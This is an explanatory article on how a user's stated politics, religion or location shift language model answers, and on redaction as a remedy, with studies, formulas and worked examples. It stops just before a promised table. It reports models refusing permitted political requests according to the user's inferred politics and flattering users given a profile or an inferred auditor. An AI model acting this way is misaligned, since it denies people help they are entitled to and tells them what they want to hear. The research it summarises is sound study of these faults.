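# Political affiliation, religion and location as sources of bias in language model outputs, and whether redaction reduces it

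## What quasi-identifiers, output bias and redaction are

A large language model (LLM) generates text in response to a prompt, and prompts often reveal personal details. A tenant asking about a deposit may name their town, and a CV may list a church youth group or a summer spent canvassing for a party. These details can change the model's answer even when they are irrelevant to the request. One remedy is redaction, which means removing them before the text reaches the model. The terms used to describe redaction come mostly from privacy research, while the methods for measuring unequal treatment come from fairness research, and the two fields have somewhat different goals for redaction.

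### Identifiers and sensitive attributes

A direct identifier, such as a full name, passport number or email address, singles out a person by itself. A quasi-identifier cannot do that alone but may do it in combination with others. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) gives nationality, occupation, gender, place of work and date of birth as examples. The textbook example of combination is birth date, ZIP code (a US postal district) and sex. Thousands of Americans share any given birth date, thousands live in a typical ZIP code, and about half share a sex, but the three facts together single out 87 per cent of the US population, according to a figure cited in *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026). Papadopoulou and colleagues cite a lower estimate of 63 to 78 per cent.

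Sánchez and colleagues also re-identified someone themselves, using Google searches that had gone through the anonymisation the European Commission prescribed in July 2026. Someone had asked for the password to an email account whose address contained a first name, a surname and a birth year. The Commission's filter let the name through because it was common enough. The birth year and the province of the search were enough to trace the account's owner.

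Nobody can list all the quasi-identifiers in free text in advance. Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, removed every named entity (such as people, organisations and places) from Wikipedia biographies. A model they had trained to match biographies to profiles still picked the right person for about 80 per cent of the texts, out of some 728,000 profiles. When they instead removed every word that also appeared in the person's profile, the model picked the right person for 32 per cent.

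Political affiliation, religion and location are all quasi-identifiers. Knowing that someone is a Quaker narrows the search for them only a little, but also knowing which village they live in may narrow it to one household. Privacy research also treats politics and religion as sensitive in their own right, worth hiding even when nobody is trying to identify the person. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, includes political opinions and religious beliefs, but not location, in its special categories of data, along with health and sexual orientation. In the court cases that Papadopoulou and colleagues use, annotators marked separately whether a phrase helps to identify someone and whether it reveals a confidential attribute, and a phrase can do both.

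Redaction means removing or masking attributes in a text before the model reads it. Its original purpose was to prevent identification. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines redaction as the removal of information for legal or security purposes and covers only the risk of disclosure.

Preventing bias is a different aim from preventing identification, because a model can treat someone worse knowing only what group they belong to. Under k-anonymity, a common privacy standard, at least k records must share each combination of quasi-identifier values in the data, so that an attacker has at most a one-in-k chance of picking the right person. Thirty identical messages from thirty Muslim users would meet this standard with k = 30, but a model reading any of them would still learn the writer's religion. Redacting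 for fairness relies instead on fairness through unawareness, the view that a decision is fair if the decider does not see the protected attribute.

### How an attribute reaches a model

A cue is anything in the text that can indicate an attribute to a model. The plainest cue is a direct statement, such as "I am Muslim" or "I live in Leeds". A proxy is a cue that is correlated with the attribute but doesn't state it, such as a language spoken, a place of volunteering or a name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of bias linked to users' names, cites a survey in which Muslim respondents assumed that their name was among the most important things that might bias an LLM against them.

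Writing style is also a cue, and it is harder to remove because it runs through the whole text. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) studies this cue.

Other cues come from outside the user's message. ChatGPT's Memory feature stores facts from earlier chats, including facts the user only implied. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats at the time of their study. Users can also write a standing profile, called custom instructions, which may mention religion or anything else. When the researchers supplied names through Memory and through custom instructions, the gender biases they measured with the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.97).

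An operator can put the attribute into the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Many experiments do this. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) tested several wordings and found that "I am" followed by the identity alone often led models to answer as if the identity were their own, with replies that began "As a physically disabled person, I cannot answer". Adding "You are a helpful assistant" at the start stopped this completely, and models still recognised the user's identity in 92 per cent of checks.

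A stored attribute can shape an answer that never mentions it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that were given a user profile and retrieved memories, and had them consider before answering whether the question called for either. This largely eliminated needless references to the profile but did much less to reduce flattery. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 34.0 per cent on resisting agreement with the user for its own sake, compared with 99.8 per cent when it had no profile. Searching answers for mentions of a person's religion or party would therefore miss a good part of the effect.

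### The person asking and the person judged

The attribute may belong to the person asking or to a person the model is judging. A jobseeker who asks a chatbot to improve a CV is the asker, but if an employer gives the same CV to a model for screening, the jobseeker is the person judged. Eloundou and colleagues use "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the user and "third-person fairness" for fairness towards people whom a system ranks for a loan, a sentence or a job. One prompt can involve both. In their example, Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, and the answer affects them both.

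When bias affects someone asking the model a question, they get a less accurate answer or a refusal. Someone the model is assessing may lose a job or a loan, which the British government's guidance *LLM Bias* calls allocational harm, as distinct from the representational harm of portraying a group badly. People asking questions can leave out their religion if they think of it, though sometimes they want the model to use it, for example when asking for a recipe. People being assessed rarely see the prompt, so whoever runs the screening decides whether to redact it.

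The two situations need separate evidence, because a model could answer Catholics and Hindus equally well and still rank their CVs differently. Vijjini and colleagues distinguish the two as personalisation bias (the user's identity changes the quality of the answer) and subject bias (the model produces unsafe or stereotyped content about a group). They exclude persona bias, which appears when someone tells the model to speak as a member of a group.

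### When a difference counts as bias

*LLM Bias* defines bias as systematically favouring certain groups, perspectives or outcomes over others, which is reasonable but hard to test. A testable definition uses a counterfactual pair, two prompts that differ in only one attribute. Output bias is a difference between the two answers that the task does not justify.

One pair of answers can't establish a difference, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose it suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. Then a quarter of random pairs will give the woman teaching and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype, and another quarter will show the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotypical ones, which in this case leaves zero. Small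 changes in wording can also affect the result. For one request for project ideas, the answers varied with the user's name until the researchers changed "5" to "some", after which both names drew the same range.

The harder part is deciding whether a difference in answers is justified. A tenant in Berlin and a tenant in Texas should get different answers about eviction because the law is different. A Baptist and a Hindu who ask whether a lump that has lasted six weeks needs a doctor should get the same answer. Many cases are less clear, and *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects many of them. A US clothing store with a no-headwear rule may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law on religious accommodation protects a hijab. A synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews.

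Most tests of bias don't allow for cases where groups should be treated differently. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 took equal treatment as the ideal in every case. A model that described Texan law to the tenant in Berlin would look fair on such a test. Their own benchmark covers eight areas, each with 1,000 questions where the model should distinguish between groups and 1,000 where it should not. One of its scores is the share of the first set for which the model picks the right group. Guessing would give a third.

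They also separate questions of fact from questions of value. It is largely a matter of fact which religious groups can plausibly claim asylum from a given country, but it is a matter of value whether assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist is more harmful than assuming it of an atheist. People who disagree about the second question will count different outputs as biased, and no definition of output bias removes that disagreement. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids it by using tasks where the user's identity should make no difference, such as general-knowledge questions with a known right answer.

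### Personalisation bias as a number

With a score for each group, a researcher can condense the differences into one figure. Personalisation bias (PB), in the form that Zhang and colleagues use, is the average distance of each group's score from the mean score across groups:

PB = (1/n) Σ |s_i − s̄|

Here n is the number of groups, s_i is the score for group i, and s̄ is the mean of the scores. Suppose a model answers 79 per cent of questions correctly for Muslim users, 80 per cent for Christian users and 81 per cent for Hindu users. The mean is 80, the distances from it are 1, 0 and 1, and PB is 2/3, or about 0.67 percentage points.

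The vertical bars remove the sign, so swapping the Muslim and Hindu scores still gives a PB of 0.67. PB alone therefore doesn't show which group is worse off, or whether the same group is worse off on every task.

Averaging can also hide a large loss. If 17 groups score 80 and one scores 71, the mean is 79.5 and PB is only about 0.94, even though one group scores nine points below the rest. If stating any religion lowered every group's score by ten points, PB would be zero. Detecting that loss requires a comparison with prompts that state no identity, which Zhang and colleagues also ran. Chance can also inflate PB. Because PB cannot fall below zero, random variation in the answers will usually make it positive even for a model with no bias.

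PB values from the two papers should not be compared, because the papers calculate them differently. Vijjini and colleagues, who introduced the term, square the distances, average them and take the square root. Their formula gives 0.82 for the scores of 79, 80 and 81, and about 2.06 for the case with one disadvantaged group, since squaring gives more weight to outliers. It can also combine safety and accuracy in a single figure.

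### Forms of redaction

Methods of removing an attribute from a text differ in what information they leave the model. Here is one prompt under five of them.

| Form | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm Catholic, I vote Labour and I rent a flat in Leeds. Can my landlord keep my deposit because I painted a wall? |
| Deletion | I rent a flat. Can my landlord keep my deposit because I painted a wall? |
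| Placeholder | I'm RELIGION, I vote PARTY and I rent a flat in CITY. Can my landlord keep my deposit because I painted a wall? |
| Generalisation | I'm religious, I vote for a national party and I rent a flat in the United Kingdom. Can my landlord keep my deposit because I painted a wall? |
| False value | I'm Hindu, I vote Conservative and I rent a flat in Glasgow. Can my landlord keep my deposit because I painted a wall? |
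| Selective redaction | I rent a flat in Leeds. Can my landlord keep my deposit because I painted a wall? |

Deletion is the most thorough, but here it removes the location, which the model needs because housing law depends on the place. For a similar reason, *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) reserves suppression for cases where no safer alternative exists. A placeholder keeps the sentence intact but reveals that the writer chose to mention religion. A badly chosen placeholder reveals more. *De-Identification Profile*, guidance on masking health records, warns that replacing "George Washington" with "PRESIDENT" may identify him just as well.

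Generalisation keeps some of the information, but perhaps not enough. "The United Kingdom" is too broad to answer the tenant's question, because Scotland and England have separate housing law. Replacing the real value with a false one produces the most natural text but carries the most risk. The model may give somebody in Leeds an answer that is correct for Glasgow. If the false value turns a Catholic into a Hindu, or a Labour voter into a Conservative, the answer may reflect any bias the model has about the new group instead.

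Selective redaction removes only the attributes that are irrelevant to the request. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a detection program finds the identity terms in the query, an LLM classifies each one by whether removing it would change the information needed for an answer, and another LLM rewrites the query without the irrelevant ones. When a high-school student asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, the rewrite should drop "high-school student" and keep "Jewish". In a manual check of 500 queries, the rewrites matched human judgement 98.8 per cent of the time. The system wrongly dropped "woman" from a question about what a woman's short hair means, and it wrongly kept "full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to, apparently because the topics were close.

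How much irrelevant detail there is to remove depends on the attribute. In *CAPID*, Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,307 questions containing personal details and labelled each detail as relevant or not. Location was relevant in 48 per cent of cases, belief in 29 per cent and names in 1 per cent. LLMs generated the questions and were told to include both relevant and irrelevant details, so the percentages don't show how often real users overshare. The gap between location and belief is still plausible, and it suggests that redacting all locations will remove needed information more often than redacting all mentions of religion.

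All these forms of redaction act only on what the person or program doing the redacting recognises. Zhang and colleagues cover stated identities and leave writing style, earlier conversation and expressed preferences to future work. Leakage is how well someone can still predict an attribute from a text after redaction. Researchers can also look for the attribute inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. Activation editing changes those numbers while the model runs, without changing the text, so that the attribute influences the answer less.

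## Experiments that change a stated political affiliation

The simplest way to test whether a model treats people differently because of their politics is to send it counterfactual pairs, which are prompts that are identical except that one begins "I am a Democrat" and the other "I am a Republican". If the answers differ consistently over many pairs, those words caused the difference. The method also works when the model judges someone else. For example, an experimenter can add a Democratic campaign job to one copy of a CV and a Republican one to another.

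These experiments don't measure how often people mention their party to a chatbot. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, tested such statements on a large scale but did not expect real users to introduce themselves that way. The experiments also don't cover political views that a user implies but doesn't state.

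### A model's lean and its reaction to the user

A model's political lean is the position its answers take when the prompt contains no information about the user. Its reaction is how far the answers move when the user states an affiliation. Suppose researchers score answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Model A scores −3 whoever is asking, so it leans left and doesn't react. Model B scores 0 when the user states no party, −4 for a Democrat and +4 for a Republican, so it has no lean but reacts strongly. Redacting the user's party would bring all of B's scores to 0 and leave A's at −3.

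A model's political lean is hard to measure. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions, in 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other settings. Most models scored as left-wing and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format each affected the scores considerably. Random answers average out to the centre in this design, so a small model that barely responds to the content of the questions can look moderate. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models from five countries took similar positions on abstract questions but were closer to the centre on concrete ones.

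A model's score on a political questionnaire may also mix its own lean with its reaction to the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model taking such a questionnaire adapts to the person it infers is asking. In one test of this, the researchers took the 30 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans and asked models both for their own answers and for the answers the asker wanted to hear. If a model assumes that anyone giving it a political questionnaire is probably a Democrat, part of its left-wing score is a reaction to that assumed user, even if the prompt doesn't describe one.

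### Answers to election questions

Cen and colleagues put 573 questions about the 2024 US presidential election to 12 models, most of them daily, from July to November of that year. They asked each question in 22 ways: once plainly, and otherwise with an added instruction or a statement about the user, such as a party, race or gender. To compare two answers they converted each into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine distance between the lists u and v:

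distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The average distance between answers to users with different stated identities was at least about 0.08 for every model in the analysis. Stated identities changed Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers the most and, for the most part, GPT-4's the least. GPT-4o's answers changed more with party than with any other identity. Its answers to Democrats and Republicans differed from each other and from its answers to all the other groups. Its answers to users who stated no identity were slightly closer to its answers to Republicans than to its answers to Democrats.

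A distance of 0.08 means little without a baseline, because the models' answers also changed from day to day, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words. The researchers used questions about election procedure as a rough baseline, since identity should make no difference to those answers. Most models' answers varied more than this baseline on questions about the candidates and the significance of the election.

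In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the debate over healthcare before 2024. For a Democrat, the answer began with expanded access and affordability and ended with the growing support for Medicare for All, a proposal for public insurance. For a Republican, it began with reducing government involvement, lowering costs and increasing consumer choice, then went on to health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. Both answers covered the dispute over the Affordable Care Act, and they did not contradict each other on any fact. They differed in order, emphasis and wording. Order mattered more than usual because the researchers cut off every answer at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so both answers stopped mid-sentence and left out whatever Claude would have said next.

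Cosine distance can't separate a change of substance from a change of style. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) therefore recruited 5,760 people to rate pairs of answers for similarity in "deep meaning", which included facts, tone and framing but not formatting or sentence structure. The answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had answered 186 of the questions on a single day. Raters chose one of four levels, from very dissimilar (0) to very similar (1), and nearly every pair received five ratings, about 14,400 in all. Most of the 72 comparisons concerned race, and nine concerned party. For each of the three models, these nine compared Democrat with Republican, and each party with no stated party.

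Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers collected them for only 40 of the 186 pairs in each comparison and had an AI model score all 186. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. In its simplest form:

estimate = mean human rating + (mean AI score for all pairs − mean AI score for the rated pairs)

Suppose the human ratings average 0.72, and the AI scores average 0.82 on the same 40 pairs but 0.80 on all 186. The rated pairs were slightly more alike than the full set, so the estimate falls from 0.72 to 0.70. The paper's new method first corrects the AI scores using human ratings from the other 71 comparisons, which narrowed the confidence intervals. For the human ratings, the paper reports the widths of those intervals but not the similarity scores. It also sets no threshold below which two answers count as meaningfully different. We therefore know that stating a party changed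 the answers to election questions, but not how much of the change was substantive.

### ChatGPT with a political profile

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested the ChatGPT product running GPT-4o, whereas Cen and colleagues had sent their questions directly to the underlying models. The two political profiles in this study each consisted of four opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters in the US, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and did not name a party. The researchers entered these opinions as custom instructions and, separately, got ChatGPT to store them in its Memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account with no profile.

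ChatGPT's answers changed considerably with the political affiliation in its custom instructions. When asked for three things that would improve the world, it listed church programmes, fewer regulations on innovation and securing borders under the Republican instructions, and universal education, action on climate change and the promotion of human rights under the Democratic ones. When asked for the world's three biggest problems, it put climate change first for the Democratic profile. It left climate change out for the Republican profile and listed armed conflict, economic inequality and technological disruption.

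Factual content changed less. ChatGPT described the effects of climate change in much the same way to everyone. It told every profile that voter registration was necessary, but mentioned problems with the current system only to the Democratic profiles and the account with no profile. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu did not check the answers for accuracy, so they could have missed an error that appeared for only one side.

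They also measured the overlap in wording between answers using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. The average similarity between the Republican and Democratic profiles was 0.24, whether the opinions came through custom instructions or Memory. With custom instructions, similarity to the no-profile answers was 0.32 for the Democratic answers and 0.26 for the Republican ones. The researchers took this as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left by default.

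The figures are too noisy to be strong evidence. The researchers asked six of the eight questions only once in each condition. The two sets of Republican answers, one from custom instructions and one from Memory, overlapped by 0.23, less than either overlapped with its Democratic counterpart. When the researchers repeated the question about recent news on another day, ChatGPT gave the same profile mostly different stories.

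The Memory profiles were not well matched either. ChatGPT saved support for diversity programmes after one message, but it answered opposition to them with counterarguments for 20 messages and saved that view only when the researchers told it to remember. The custom instructions allow a cleaner comparison because the two sets of opinions were almost exact opposites. These instructions also produced the most openly partisan advice.

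When a user states political opinions, a model's answers may change because of the opinions themselves or because of the party they suggest. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates these effects by having simulated users state a political identity, an opinion or both to 13 models. In the part of the study where the models were also assigned a role, the user's stated identity accounted for roughly 4 to 15 per cent of the variation in the models' political stance. Stated identity therefore has some effect beyond that of the opinions that usually go with it.

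### Refusals

A model can also respond to a user's politics by refusing to help. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, studied this in GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Each conversation began with a short biography of an imaginary user, which ChatGPT had written. A sensitive request followed, such as one to argue for nationalising all major industries. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply was a refusal.

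| Type of request | Refusals to conservative users | Refusals to liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning political request | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning political request | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was much more likely to refuse a request that went against the user's politics. The researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some but not all of 22 trial users, so the finding is the gap between the two columns, and the percentages are not refusal rates for ordinary political requests. For requests about dangerous or illegal information, the user's politics made no significant difference overall.

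Li and colleagues then tested whether GPT-3.5 responded to American football fans as if it had inferred their politics. For each imaginary fan, they calculated how closely the pattern of refusals matched the average pattern for conservative users, and subtracted how closely it matched the average for liberals. A positive score means that GPT-3.5 treated the fan more like a conservative than a liberal. Across the teams of the National Football League, this score had a correlation of 0.42 with how Republican each team's real fans are. The score also reflected the difference between the two Los Angeles teams, the Rams and the more liberal Chargers, so GPT-3.5 was not responding to the city alone. If a biography had included both "I am a conservative" and "I support the Dallas Cowboys", deleting the first statement would have left the second, which had a similar effect.

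Politics didn't fully explain the differences in how often GPT-3.5 refused fans of different football teams. It refused Chargers fans most often in every category, including requests with no political content, and the researchers could only suggest that connotations of the team's name, city or fans might be the reason. They also warned that biographies written by ChatGPT are closer to stereotypes than to real people, and that the effects might disappear in later versions.

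The newer evidence is mixed. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models political questions along with user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Llama 3.1 8B refused conservative users 34.6 per cent of the time, 1.6 times its rate for liberals, and Llama 4 Scout also refused conservatives more often. Both did so whatever the topic, whereas GPT-3.5 refused users on each side more often when they asked for the other side's arguments. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, refusals were rare, and none of the 13 models refused when users stated only an opinion. Refusing people because of their politics thus seems to be a fault of particular models, so testing one model reveals little about others.

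### Helpful adaptation and flattery

Some adaptation to a user's politics is useful. A Republican who asks how to volunteer in a local campaign does not need the address of the county Democratic party. People who enter their opinions in the custom instructions box labelled "Anything else ChatGPT should know about you?" presumably expect them to affect its answers. Cen and colleagues describe a trade-off between responding to what users say about themselves and staying neutral about an election. They also doubt that developers can completely stop models from reacting to what users say about themselves, since developers train them to be sensitive to a user's exact words.

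The argument against personalising answers is that users hear their own views back and mistake them for information. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu worry about echo chambers, and suggest that chatbots should personalise answers only where precision and neutrality don't matter, and give everyone the same answer when they want information. That rule works for questions about the effects of climate change, but it is harder to apply to a question like how to improve America, which has no neutral answer and which a chatbot could reasonably treat as a request for ideas the user would like.

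How a model's answers change with the user's stated affiliation matters more than whether they change. Nobody has a good reason to want different facts because of their party. Refusals that depend on the user's party are nearly as hard to defend, because the people refused are often trying to understand their opponents. A liberal student preparing for a debate, for example, needs the case against gun control more than a conservative who already knows it. Li and colleagues point out, though, that a model that refuses too little may give someone distressing or incorrect material.

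People will disagree most about emphasis. The Republican who asked about healthcare got an accurate answer that focused on Republican priorities, and might well have preferred it. But the question was about the debate, and an answer that gives one side more space describes the debate less well. Users also can't tell that this has happened, because they see only one answer and nothing in it indicates that someone from the other party would have got a different one. That seems a good enough reason to keep the user's party out of the prompt for questions about what is true or what other people think. When users want help acting on their own views, however, removing it would make the answer worse.

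### When a model judges someone else

A job applicant gains nothing when an employer's model adapts to their politics. Treating applicants differently on that basis is bias, except in a few jobs, such as working for a party. There is less evidence on this than on chatbots' answers.

In 2023 Veldanda and colleagues adapted a well-known field experiment on hiring, in which employers received matched CVs under typically white or Black names. They varied race, gender and political affiliation, and tested how language models summarised CVs and matched them to job categories. The models were consistent across race and gender, but some did worse than others on political affiliation. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) criticises the study for using CVs taken from the web, which differed in education, experience and skills and so made it hard to isolate the effect of race. It also found that the direction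 of racial bias reversed between generations of models, so a result from 2023 is a poor guide to the models employers use now.

Newer hiring tests have mostly not examined political affiliation. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), most of them change only the applicant's first name, and their findings conflict. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) used instructions that told models not to let political orientation influence their decisions, but it is known for its findings on race and gender bias. Simple instructions against bias failed once the prompts included realistic context, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Whether an instruction to ignore party would work any better is an open question.

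*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) grouped CVs from five US states by how each state voted in 2020. Minority applicants received significantly higher scores only if they came from the Democratic states, and the bias against Black men appeared greater in the Republican states. The researchers called this suggestive at most, because the five states differ in many ways and the prompts never mentioned politics.

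In the largest recent test with a political result, *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose the ten best social media posts from random sets of 100. They used posts from three platforms and six instructions, with 100 trials for each combination. For Twitter/X, they had two other language models infer each author's leaning from the author's profile bio and sample posts, and accepted a label when both agreed. The models choosing the posts saw only the posts' text.

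Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9 per cent of the available Twitter/X posts and, on average, about 27 per cent of the chosen ones. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4 per cent of the available posts and about 39 per cent of the chosen ones. They still had the larger share, so Pagan and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that the selections invert the platform's political composition. The shift towards left-leaning authors almost vanished when the researchers asked for posts likely to be popular, and it was largest when they asked for posts that would provoke debate.

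This experiment was not counterfactual, because it didn't change an author's politics while keeping the post the same. The result therefore can't separate a preference for left-wing views from a preference for something else that left-leaning authors write more often. The researchers' analysis favours the second explanation. A post's topic, its toxicity and how polarising it was best predicted whether a model chose it, and the author's leaning added almost nothing once those were known. For example, all three models tended to choose posts about news and social issues over posts about daily life. Redacting the author's bio, which the models never saw, would not help an author whose posts were passed over because of such a preference.

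## Experiments that change a stated religion or location

Researchers can test religion and location with the same kind of counterfactual pairs they use for politics, changing "I am Christian" to "I am Muslim" or "I live in Kansas" to "I live in Kenya". Differences in the model's answers are usually easier to judge for religion than for location, because location more often changes the right answer.

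### Religion in the system prompt and in the user's message

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of naming a user's group in the system prompt, which the user never sees, and in the user's own message. The researchers used labels for 50 groups, eight of them religious or philosophical: atheism, Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Hinduism, Buddhism, paganism and indigenous beliefs. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2024.

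In one experiment, each model described each of the 50 groups in 200 words, to a reader from each of the 50 groups in turn. A classifier then scored how negative every description was. The bias for a described group j is the gap between its harshest and kindest descriptions:

B_j = max_i(s_ij) − min_i(s_ij)

Here s_ij is the negativity of the description of group j written for a reader from group i. If a description of Buddhists scores 0.40 for the reader who gets the harshest version and 0.05 for the reader who gets the kindest, B is 0.35. Neumann and colleagues averaged B over the described groups for each position, then subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average. A positive result means the system prompt produced the wider gap.

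| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku described heterosexual people in secular terms to a user who wrote "I am a Christian", but presented heterosexuality as part of God's design when the system prompt identified the user as a Christian. In another experiment, six models ranked four cases by priority, for instance for an organ transplant. For five of the six, the rankings differed more from those for an unidentified user when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

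These averages cover all 50 groups, so they don't show how much religion contributed. The two conditions also differed in wording, not just position. The system prompt named the user's group and told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" and the group. A model that slants its answer after that instruction is partly following it, so the figures in the table measure the effect of the instruction as well as the position.

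### Everyday questions designed to draw out bias

Few people ask a chatbot for 200 words about Buddhists. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, looked for bias in more ordinary requests, using a method they first released in 2025. One model writes a question with a slot for the user's religion, which can be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or Jewish. Another model answers it three times for each religion, and a judge model compares the answers. The program keeps the questions that produced the most bias, rewrites or replaces others, and generates more questions on the topics where bias turned up. It ranks questions by this score:

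score = bias × N(relevance) × N(acknowledgement) × (1 − refusal/2), where N(x) = (6 − x)/5

The judge rates bias, relevance and acknowledgement from 1 to 5. Relevance is how much the user's religion matters to the question, and acknowledgement is how openly the answers discuss the bias. Refusal is 1 if the answers differ because the model refused one group, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the answers differ strongly, with a bias rating of 4, and the model neither refuses anyone nor discusses the bias. If religion is irrelevant to the question (a relevance of 1), the score is 4. If religion is highly relevant (5), the score is 0.8, which is below the researchers' cut-off of 1.8. A request for a festival menu would therefore probably be excluded, however much the answers differed.

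The researchers ran the program on six smaller models, checked the results by hand and kept 134 questions about religion, which they put to nine stronger models. Average bias ranged from 1.43 for Claude 4 Sonnet to 1.78 for Kimi K2, on the scale from 1 (no bias) to 5 (strong bias). GPT-5 scored 1.48. Seven of the nine models scored lower on religion than on either sex or race. When the researchers replaced the stated attribute with typical first names, scores fell by about 40 per cent on average across all three attributes.

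The questions were selected by searching for ones that elicit biased answers, so low average scores on them are fairly reassuring. For the same reason, the scores don't measure how often ordinary users encounter religious bias. All nine models are at least a generation behind the current ones.

### From violent completions to religious framing

In 2021, Abid and colleagues reported that GPT-3 persistently associated Muslims with violence when it completed sentences about them, and in 2023 Hemmatian and colleagues found the same association in successors meant to be less biased. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites both studies but examines a nearly opposite problem, in which models leave religion out when answering questions about everyday ethical decisions.

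Newer models can also be overprotective. In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2024) asked five models for essays on why one group was better than another, then swapped the groups. They did this across ten attributes, including religion. The models were often more careful about groups traditionally considered disadvantaged. GPT-4, for example, would argue that women were better than men at problem-solving but not the reverse.

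When a prompt does state a religion, models may use it where it has no obvious relevance. Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for short emails in which a financial adviser recommends global stocks, a house or life insurance. The prompts described the adviser and the client as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or gave no religion. The researchers collected 432 emails in mid-2025, and only 13 to 18 per cent of those from each model were free of religious framing. That share includes the control emails, 6 per cent of the total, in which neither person had a stated religion.

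A prompt that mentions an adviser's religion gives the model some reason to use it, because the person writing the prompt presumably mentioned it for a purpose. The emails to clients with no stated religion are harder to excuse, because in 21 of 27 combinations of adviser's religion, topic and model, they appealed to the adviser's faith as though the client shared it. Telling a Muslim client about Sharia-compliant funds could be useful, but recommending less insurance to a Hindu than to a Christian in the same circumstances would be a more serious problem. This experiment would not have detected that, because Khan and colleagues studied the language of the emails and not the substance of the advice.

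Even a consistent difference in how models treat religions may not be bias. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) asked models about converting from one religion to another and about converting in the opposite direction. The models were repeatedly more positive about some conversions than about the reverse. The paper declines to call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to new members and in what they demand of them.

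Evidence on religion is still limited. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* cites a 2026 survey whose title calls religious bias in LLMs "significantly understudied". Staab and colleagues covered four religions and Khan and colleagues three, and neither study included Sikhs or Buddhists. These experiments mostly measure tone, framing and stereotypes, and they usually state the religion outright, unlike many real conversations and CVs. They offer little evidence on whether a stated religion changes a loan decision or a medical recommendation.

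### Countries and cities in the prompt

*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tested how a user's location affects answers to requests that have nothing to do with geography. The study used 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and ran each with 193 different countries as the user's location. When the user's profile gave Kiribati as the location, Qwen3-8B compared time to "a tide in Kiribati". The table shows how often answers referred to the user's country. Without a location in the prompt, the rate was at most 0.04 per cent for every model.

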